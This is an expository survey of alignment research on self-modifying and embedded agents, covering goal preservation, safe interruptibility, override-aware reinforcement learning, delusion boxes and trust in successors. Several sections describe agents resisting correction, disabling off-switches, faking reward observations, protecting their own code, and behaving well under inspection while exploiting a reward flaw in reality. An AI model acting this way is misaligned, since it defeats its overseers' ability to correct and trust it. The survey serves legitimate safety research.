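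Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with a constant 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program receives an average reward of 0.6 per step if it leaves itself alone. After the rewrite, its utility would no longer depend on how it played, and its reward from chess would fall to 0.1 per step. Counting from the step after the choice, the discounted total of a constant amount per step is ten times that amount.

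A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it values rewriting at 10 and not rewriting at 6. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes it will keep following its present policy, so it expects 6 either way. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but foresees how the rewritten program will play, so it values rewriting at 1 and not rewriting at 6.

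| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Rewriting | Not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 1 | 6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For a hedonistic agent, a policy that sets utility to a constant 1 at every step is optimal, because its value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, the highest possible.

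For an ignorant agent, the choice of rewrite never changes a policy's value, so an optimal policy may include any rewrite. The agent has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so.

The third theorem shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal for its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose actions that are optimal for that function. Suppose the agent picked a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so picking this successor would be worth strictly less than keeping the original policy. This contradicts the assumption that the first policy is optimal.

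This theorem still allows harmless rewrites, such as speeding up the agent's code or adopting a policy that would act badly only in situations that never arise. Everitt and colleagues contrast it with an earlier, weaker result by Hibbard (2012), which shows only that some optimal policy never modifies the agent and which also holds for ignorant agents.

The theorem also allows some forms of cheating. The chess program might alter the software that reports the state of the game to make it always report a win. This changes what the program observes but not its utility function, and a program that values reported wins has reason to do it.

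Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The theorems are most useful for showing that goal preservation requires an agent to foresee the effects of a rewrite and judge them by its current goals.

### Protecting the wrong goal

A realistic agent protects its goal even if the designers chose it badly. Suppose the designers decide that the chess program should have been teaching beginners, and that correcting it would lower its chess reward from 0.6 to 0.2 per step. Judged by its current goal, accepting the correction is worth 2 and avoiding it is worth 6, so the program would give up anything less than 4 to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist correction in this way. But their model covers only the rewrites an agent makes to itself, so this conclusion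 applies the realistic agent's values to a case outside the model and is not one of their theorems.

The same reasoning can defeat other safeguards. Designers may want an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, but a realistic agent would rather freeze its current function. Designers may also make an agent try random actions so that it doesn't settle on false beliefs about the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove this feature.

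A hedonistic agent may be hard to control after it rewrites itself, even though it is easy to satisfy. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open exactly which conditions lead to each case, but much depends on how the agent values being off, as it does for other agents.

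### Learning under interruption

Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a learning program follows one fixed rule for turning its history into actions, even though the actions it prefers may change. A similar distinction still appears when a person sometimes overrides a learning agent. The agent can estimate the future as if it will never be overridden, or it can take the overrides into account.

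*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person often has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. During the interruption, the agent follows a separate policy, such as stopping. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

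Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that store an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, each algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

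An interruption changes the next action, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a world with two states. Suppose a robot can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in the hall, or 1 per step by also using the workshop, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, staying in the hall is worth 1.8 and using the workshop is worth 2. If the caretaker interrupts the robot in the workshop at least half the time and makes it do something worth 0, using the workshop is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the hall, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns that the workshop is better.

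A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified version computes its learning target with an action drawn from the policy it would have followed without the interruption, instead of the action it actually took. Orseau and Armstrong also adapt an idealised agent that learns to act optimally, on average over time, in any deterministic world that a computer could generate. They prove that the adapted agent is safely interruptible and offer it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

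The Q-learning result doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it assumes a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent also has to try every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions can't always take effect, although the probability that they do can approach 1. The guarantee covers only what the agent learns in the limit, and a robot may avoid the caretaker for a long time before then.

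### Learning from other agents' interruptions

When several agents learn together, one can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still override his own car, but he is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

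Orseau and Armstrong's definition refers to the optimal policy, but in a game the best policy for one agent depends on the other agents' policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions don't stop the agents from exploring and don't affect what an agent learns from a given action in a given state.

Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent can see what all the others did, but it can fail if each agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two robots each choose between a workshop and a hall, and get a reward of 1 if they choose the same room and 0 otherwise. The second robot currently prefers the workshop but picks a room at random 20% of the time, so it goes to the hall 10% of the time. If the caretaker overrides its choice and sends it to the workshop 90% of the time, it ends up in the hall only 1% of the time, and the first robot learns that the hall is nearly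 worthless. A robot that could see both choices would learn that meeting in the hall is worth 1, however often the caretaker intervened.

Partial observability therefore brings back a problem that Q-learning had avoided, even though both robots see the full state of the world. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a signal can fix it. At the end of each step, every robot learns whether a person interrupted any of them, and it ignores the steps in which this happened. This works because, in their model, interruptions change the robots' actions but not the results of those actions. Ignoring steps because of where they led would be a mistake, since a robot that ignored every arrival in the store would conclude that it couldn't get there.

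Even with the fix, if the robots could settle into several equilibria, interruptions may make one of them more likely by affecting how often the robots try each action.

### Which algorithms adapt to overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the wrong explanation for the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. The 2017 paper attributes the difference to Q-learning being off-policy, which means it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa being on-policy, which means it learns about the policy it follows.

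They extend the MDP with a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The result is a modified-action MDP. The rule can represent a supervisor who blocks some actions, a worn motor, or an inspector who reads the program before letting it proceed. In an ordinary MDP, several learning objectives all lead to optimal policies, but in a modified-action MDP they come apart:

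- Evolution strategies try out variants of a policy and favour those that earn more reward. They look only at the total, so they take every effect of an override into account.
- Q-learning solves an equation in which the override rule does not appear. Its solution is therefore the optimal policy for a world without overrides.
- Sarsa can go either way. "Virtual" Sarsa updates its estimates using the action its policy would choose next, and it learns the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed. It allows for later overrides but assumes that its current action will go through.

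Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides, so the on-policy distinction can't explain which algorithms ignore them. Empirical Sarsa's equations don't always have a solution, but the algorithm converges when they do.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid being overridden. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for example by disabling an off-switch. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering an override, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. Evolution strategies have an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa has only the first incentive, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

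One of their experiments separates these cases. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which gives a reward of −3.

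Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both places and were repeatedly caught. Empirical Sarsa took the abort into account and chose the simulation, where it exploited the flaw for a reward of 1. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

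Ignoring overrides has a drawback, which appeared in two small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent can disable an off-switch on the way to its goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so makes many of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
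| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers would want in both worlds. This resembles the choice between ignorant and realistic agents, since an agent that doesn't foresee changes to its behaviour won't resist them but won't avoid damaging itself either. For simple overrides, designers can get both non-resistance and self-protection by choosing which action the agent records. If it records the move it tried to make, Q-learning treats drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This doesn't work when the override depends on the whole policy, as it does with the supervisor's simulation.

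Learning from reward therefore does not always make an agent resist overrides. The Q-learning result, however, concerns a program that stores a separate estimate for every state and action. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe in the same way.

### When small errors compound

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. Discounting can turn this small shortfall into a large one later. A loss of δ that begins t − 1 steps from now counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ today, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε today may accept a rewrite that will cost

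ε / γᵗ⁻¹

when that time comes. The only other limit is 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could ever earn from any point on.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the later loss can be about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it can reach the maximum of 10, meaning the rewritten agent achieves nothing as measured by its original goal. Less patient agents can deteriorate faster. If γ is 0.5, the loss can reach its maximum of 2 after eight steps.

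The agent has still lost at most 0.01 by its own discounted measure. The loss matters to people who care about later steps as much as early ones, and who may have chosen a discount factor only to make planning easier.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that can't modify itself, whose shortfall stays at ε. The comparison depends on the fixed policy coming within ε of the best in every situation it meets. If it did so only at the start, it too could make its mistakes later. Self-modification also lets a policy with a good record hand over to one without such a record.

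Other imperfections do not compound. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. If γ is 0.9, its loss is at most 0.2, however long it runs. If instead its beliefs about what it will observe next are wrong by 0.01, its loss is at most about 1.65. The loss from a discount factor that is too low doesn't grow either. In each case the agent judges every rewrite by the same slightly mistaken standard, and it never picks a successor that is worse by that standard.

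These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that agents will usually do so badly. Their agent can rewrite itself completely at any time, and nobody corrects it. It also does not explicitly know that it is unreliable, and knowing this might make it more cautious. They conclude that goal preservation is robust to small errors in what an agent knows or wants, but not to small errors in its choices.

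### When others can read the goal

Even a perfect optimiser may change its goal if other agents can see that goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) expand on the exceptions to goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom had noted. They argue that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old function better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change.

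In one of their examples, an agent promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose her kindness is worth 10 to the agent and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once Alice has been nice, the agent does better by keeping the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets 0. If the agent visibly changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking its word, keeping the promise scores 7 and breaking it scores 5. Alice can then trust the agent and be nice, which raises its utility from 0 to 7 as measured by its old utility function.

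This agent doesn't contradict the third theorem, even though it values the future exactly as a realistic agent does. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations don't depend on its rewrites, except through the actions it then takes. Alice breaks this assumption because she responds to the rewrite itself, much as the second driver in Chicken responds to locked steering. Economists study similar cases as strategic delegation, in which someone gains by appointing a representative with different preferences.

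The direction of the change depends on the game. If two agents have to divide $100 or get nothing, one that visibly won't accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. Being known to be honest can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker knows the castle is strong, it leaves it alone and the agent gets 10. If it knows the castle is weak, it destroys it and the agent gets 0. If it can't tell, it raids the fields and the agent gets 7. When everyone knows that the agent can't lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, because it would have said so if the castle were strong. It therefore averages 5. When everyone knows that it can lie, it gets 7 every time.

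Agents also gain more from appearing to change their goals than from changing them. Others will therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and may suspect a hidden mechanism that will later restore the old goal. An agent whose goal has changed also has reason to search for such a mechanism, because returning to the old goal would be a loss by the standard of the new one. The agent therefore still has an incentive to preserve its goal, but that goal is now the new one.

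A series of goal changes can each be sensible when made, yet lead to a bad result by the standard of the agent's original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To earn each other's trust, both adopt a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They accept because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their shared goal. The agent that originally wanted paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse for paperclips, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

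Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than any other to keep its goal, since it doesn't need to win anyone's trust. At the other extreme, where many agents with the same technology compete to survive and can't agree to limit the competition, those that give up a little more of their original goals to become better allies or harder targets will survive at the expense of the rest. Almost nothing of the original goals may remain. The argument is verbal and depends on rivals being able to verify each other's goals, which may be difficult for complicated programs.

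### Rewrites that damage later learning

A rewrite can also leave an agent's goal intact but make the agent worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that judge a rewrite by how much it increases utility on limited data.

Suppose a program labels points on a line as plus or minus using the sign of a polynomial. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, but a quadratic can. In general, polynomials of degree d can fit every labelling of d + 1 points, but not of any larger set. The number d + 1 is the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of predictors is. The more flexible the family, the more examples the program needs before a good fit to past data is reliable evidence of accurate predictions.

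Now suppose the program can raise the degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. Polynomials of any one degree are learnable, but if the degree can rise without limit, the program can eventually fit any labels on any number of points. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, still holds if and only if the set of all predictors the program could reach has finite VC dimension.

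They propose accepting a rewrite only if the new predictors belong to a family of limited flexibility that the designers fixed in advance, and the error on separate validation data falls by more than chance could explain. Suppose the validation data measure the error rate of every predictor in that family to within 2 percentage points, and the designers want each rewrite to reduce the true error by at least 1 point. The measured error must then fall by at least 5 points, because the old and new measurements could each be off by 2 points. If the program starts with a true error of 30% and the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, it can accept at most 20 rewrites.

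An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often predict well even without a useful worst-case guarantee. Their proof that an agent will keep making itself more flexible assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility. For an agent without that reward, they show only that it may cross the limit if nothing stops it. The theorems also assume independent examples from an unchanging source, whereas an agent that acts in the world affects what it sees next.

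The two tests protect learning only while they remain in place. An agent that can rewrite them may have a reason to weaken them when they block a change that would increase its utility. Wang and colleagues say that designers must either make the tests impossible to alter or require every alteration to preserve the limit. Something then has to enforce that requirement, which creates a regress they do not claim to have solved. An agent that tries to prove its successor safe faces the same regress.

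## What can be proved when the agent is part of the world it models?

The self-modifying agents in the last section could rewrite their policies, but they were still dualistic, because all their calculations, including any test that guarded a rewrite, ran outside their world. An embedded agent's calculations run inside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such an agent as also being smaller than its environment and made of similar parts.

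If the robot's computer stands in the store, three assumptions behind the earlier theorems fail. First, an optimal agent in an MDP knows the whole state and has a plan for every state. But if describing the building takes a million bits and the robot's memory is a thousand of those bits, the memory can't hold a full description of the building, let alone a plan for each of its states. Second, a leak or the caretaker could now change the robot's policy. Third, an accurate model of the building has to include the computer, and therefore the model itself. The robot may need to predict its next action while it is still deciding what to do.

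### Why AIXI has no concept of its own hardware

The standard example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, discussed earlier. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take actions as input and output observations and rewards. A program of k bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and AIXI discards every program that conflicts with what it has observed. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs, assuming it will choose the same way at every later step. No computer can carry out this calculation in full.

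*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI can learn that the buttons have stopped working, because its hypotheses about the world include programs that ignore its actions. A store robot running AIXI could therefore learn that its wheels stop responding when the store floods. But AIXI always plans as if the same optimal rule will choose its later actions, so the robot can't foresee a flood that leaves the wheels working but damages the program that steers them. AIXI also can't be one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

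Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent with this blind spot may take large risks. Dualism can therefore remove a motive for self-protection, since such an agent has no reason to keep the store dry to protect its own program.

### Agents that can fake their observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, embedded variants of AIXI in two stages. In the first, nothing can change the agent's code, but its observations pass through a "delusion box" that the agent can program to replace any observation with another.

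An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it could expect an average reward of 0.6 without the box, it will do this by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal depends on its observations fakes the right observations if that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that seeks to predict its observations makes them trivial to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

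In the second stage, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code, although a separate, infinitely fast computer still runs it. Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is intact and 0 otherwise. They compare it with the reward-seeking agent in a special case where the environment can replace the agent's code with only one other program, which makes the box show a reward of 0. The agent can fake its reward and still observe the rest of the world.

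An optimal reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact, and its reward is 0 after its code is replaced. The survival agent's utility is likewise 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. So if both agents know their environment, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

The result depends on what the replacement program does. If that program also set the box to show 1, the reward-seeking agent would get 1 at every step with or without its original code, so it would be indifferent to losing that code. The modeller sets the value of being replaced, much as the modeller of an MDP sets the reward for being off.

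The other agents protect their code to different degrees:

| Agent | Uses the delusion box | Protects its code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Exactly like the survival agent, in the special case |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Much like the survival agent, in a similar special case |
| Goal-seeking | Probably, once it is safe | Depends on the goal |
| Knowledge-seeking | Not constantly | Yes, in order to keep learning |

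The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees, so it can't watch for threats while it uses the box. The goal-seeking agent has a similar problem, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Staying intact satisfies the survival agent but not the knowledge-seeking agent. Even the survival agent can protect itself badly. If an action once led the environment to delete the agent's code for a step, the agent may never try that action again, and so never discover that it has become harmless.

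Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

### An agent that its environment computes

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment can alter the agent's memory. In some such environments, only truly random behaviour can be optimal. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes further and removes the separate computer that runs the agent. The agent is a set of bits in the environment, and the environment's laws determine how those bits change, as the laws of physics do for a real computer.

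If πₜ stands for the agent's bits at step t, the value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the bits πₜ next, u is the utility of the history so far, γₜ is a discount factor, and the sum runs over all possible values of πₜ. The formula contains no actions or observations. The only choice is the initial program π₁, which the programmers pick from all programs up to some maximum length.

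Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. Part of the agent is a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that avoids them for longest. This may require sophisticated learning about the agent's surroundings. But the drive to survive comes from the utility function. If utility were 1 only after something destroyed the heart, the best initial program would get the heart destroyed as soon as possible.

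The utility function doesn't have to appear anywhere in the agent's bits, and the boundary between agent and environment may soon disappear. After the first step, πₜ can stand for whatever part of the world the utility function depends on, including the whole world. It is then unclear what it would mean for the agent to die.

This generality makes it hard to prove anything about how such agents behave. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about ρ, which describes the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) points out that the framework provides no way to compute ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter write that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

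An environment that can read an agent's code can reward that agent less than others. For every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), the environment also simulates the agent, and is a universal computer, meaning it can run any algorithm. The paper describes an agent's abilities by its input-output behaviour, and measures the complexity of that behaviour by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it.

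### Learning to predict one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. Their agent, joint AIXI, still has separate actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation and a reward. But it predicts actions and percepts with a single probability distribution, as if the same laws produced them.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple rule. Suppose a robot presses 0 or 1 at each step, and a screen repeats the digit. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of key presses, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct digit does not converge to 1. No computer program can generate such a sequence.

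The failure disappears if the agent normalises its predictions, dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their total so that they add up to 1. It then learns the copying rule for every sequence of key presses, as well as any other computable deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts.

Together, these theorems show that, in the long run, joint AIXI gives almost no probability to the wrong digit but repeatedly gives a non-negligible probability to no digit appearing at all. If this missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the robot repeatedly predicts a real chance that it will die, even though the screen keeps copying its key presses.

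These results concern only prediction. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because the agent's hypotheses don't include its true method of choosing, which is too hard to compute. Joint AIXI's choices may never produce one of the bad sequences, so it is still unknown whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. It is also unknown whether the normalised version can learn environments that involve chance.

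### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include the agent's own behaviour. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer can always answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than p. It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

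The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

Wyeth and Hutter credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with using reflective oracles to build reflective AIXI. The agent and its hypotheses have access to the same oracle, so the hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent and others like it. A computer can approximate one such oracle by revising its answers for as long as necessary, which makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate, in one sense, than the original. But reflective AIXI still uses unlimited computation,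 so the oracle does not make the agent smaller than its world. It is also unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes, including its own behaviour and that of the other agents, so its actions can be evidence about what the others will do.

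Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two robots get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the first robot regards the second robot's choice as independent of its own, it always does better by defecting. Now suppose it thinks that the other robot will make the same choice with probability s, whatever that choice is. It then expects

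- 3s from cooperating
- s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s from defecting

Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7. If the robots are identical, s is 1, and the choice is between 3 and 1.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting even against an identical copy, since one robot's choice doesn't cause the other's. Embedding alone doesn't settle which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents because similarities between agents are real features of the world.

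In an embedded equilibrium, the agents' behaviour is optimal and stable given how similar they really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its behaviour relates to the others'. If the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, they provably come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Reflective oracles allow a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes every computable universe.

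If simpler universes get more weight, as in AIXI, the agents also start out expecting some similarity, because a universe with two copies of one program takes less information to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose each robot believes that if it cooperated, the other would still defect. Both then defect, which is the best response given their beliefs, and neither tests what would happen if it cooperated.

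Similarity can also change the results for Chicken, where a robot gained by visibly locking its steering. If a robot is sure that its twin will do whatever it does, locking leads to a crash worth 0, whereas swerving gives both robots 3. Both swerving is not a Nash equilibrium, because either robot could get 4 by going straight while the other swerved. The advantage of giving up an option therefore depends on both the payoffs and how the agents reason about each other. This reasoning doesn't protect anyone who isn't similar to the agents, since two copies could use it to cooperate against the caretaker.

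### Trusting a successor

The realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues keep their goals because they foresee how a rewritten version of themselves will act. An embedded agent may not be able to do this. If the new version is better at planning, the old one can't work out all the new one's choices in advance, so it needs some general reason to trust them.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that relies on formal proof. It has a default action, and takes a different one only if it finds a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose it considers a rewrite that would leave it with the same kind of proof checker and an equally good default. This looks safe, and the agent would like to reason as follows:

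1. The new version will depart from its default only if it has a proof that doing so is at least as good.
2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. So it will do at least as well as its default.

The second step fails if both versions use the same formal theory, because the theory would have to prove that everything it proves is true. For example, it would have to prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. This amounts to proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of sufficient strength can do. Löb's theorem generalises this result by showing that such a theory can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it already proves. A theory that proved this for every statement would therefore prove everything, including that the new default is the worst possible policy.

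Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 draft on "tiling" agents. These agents approve successors similar to themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite is an improvement.

An agent that simply assumes it can trust its successors can make bad decisions. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proof that a later version will. Waiting therefore seems safe, but every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its successors can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

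One partial solution lets each version of the agent trust only theories weaker than its own, so an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Another partial solution allows unlimited rewrites, but only for claims that the agent can check up to any given time, such as the claim that it hasn't destroyed the world by then. Fallenstein and Soares still consider the general problem open.

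### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system built to avoid the Löbian obstacle suffers from almost the same procrastination paradox.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which means that they do what they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. The simplest result applies when an agent picks its whole policy at once and payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it produces that behaviour. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

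Such an agent could also deal with Alice, who was nice only to an agent that would visibly reward her. It picks the policy of rewarding her and doesn't have to change its goal, as long as Alice can tell what it would do and responds only to that.

However, an agent that makes a single decision never has to trust a later self. Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that decides separately each time, and such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a green or a red button, twice, and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is more than 2/3 sure that its other press is red, it will press red.

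Their theorem for this agent assumes that such failures don't occur and that each rewrite can change only one later choice. It also assumes, in effect, that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues list this as a weakness, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it may still be indifferent between doing so and not.

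### No perfect test for improvements

Designers could let an automatic test decide which rewrites to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test can always finish while accepting every improvement and rejecting everything else.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the present program scores 0. A proposed replacement contains a copy of the test that judges whether it is an improvement, and runs that copy on its own code. It outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the test either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Randomizing the test doesn't help if its chance of error must stay below 1/3 in every case. Searching a series of proposals for just one improvement fails for a similar reason.

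A test can easily avoid accepting bad rewrites by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A test that requires proof that a rewrite is an improvement can be useful without ever accepting a bad one, but it misses infinitely many improvements.

Both guarantees hold again if the test measures only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and considers a limited number of proposals. A replacement that runs the whole test inside itself then takes too long to earn any points. But the measured score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, all too slowly for the step limit. Each rewrite makes it fast enough at one slow task and unable to do another. After five rewrites, its measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a higher step limit would reveal the loss.

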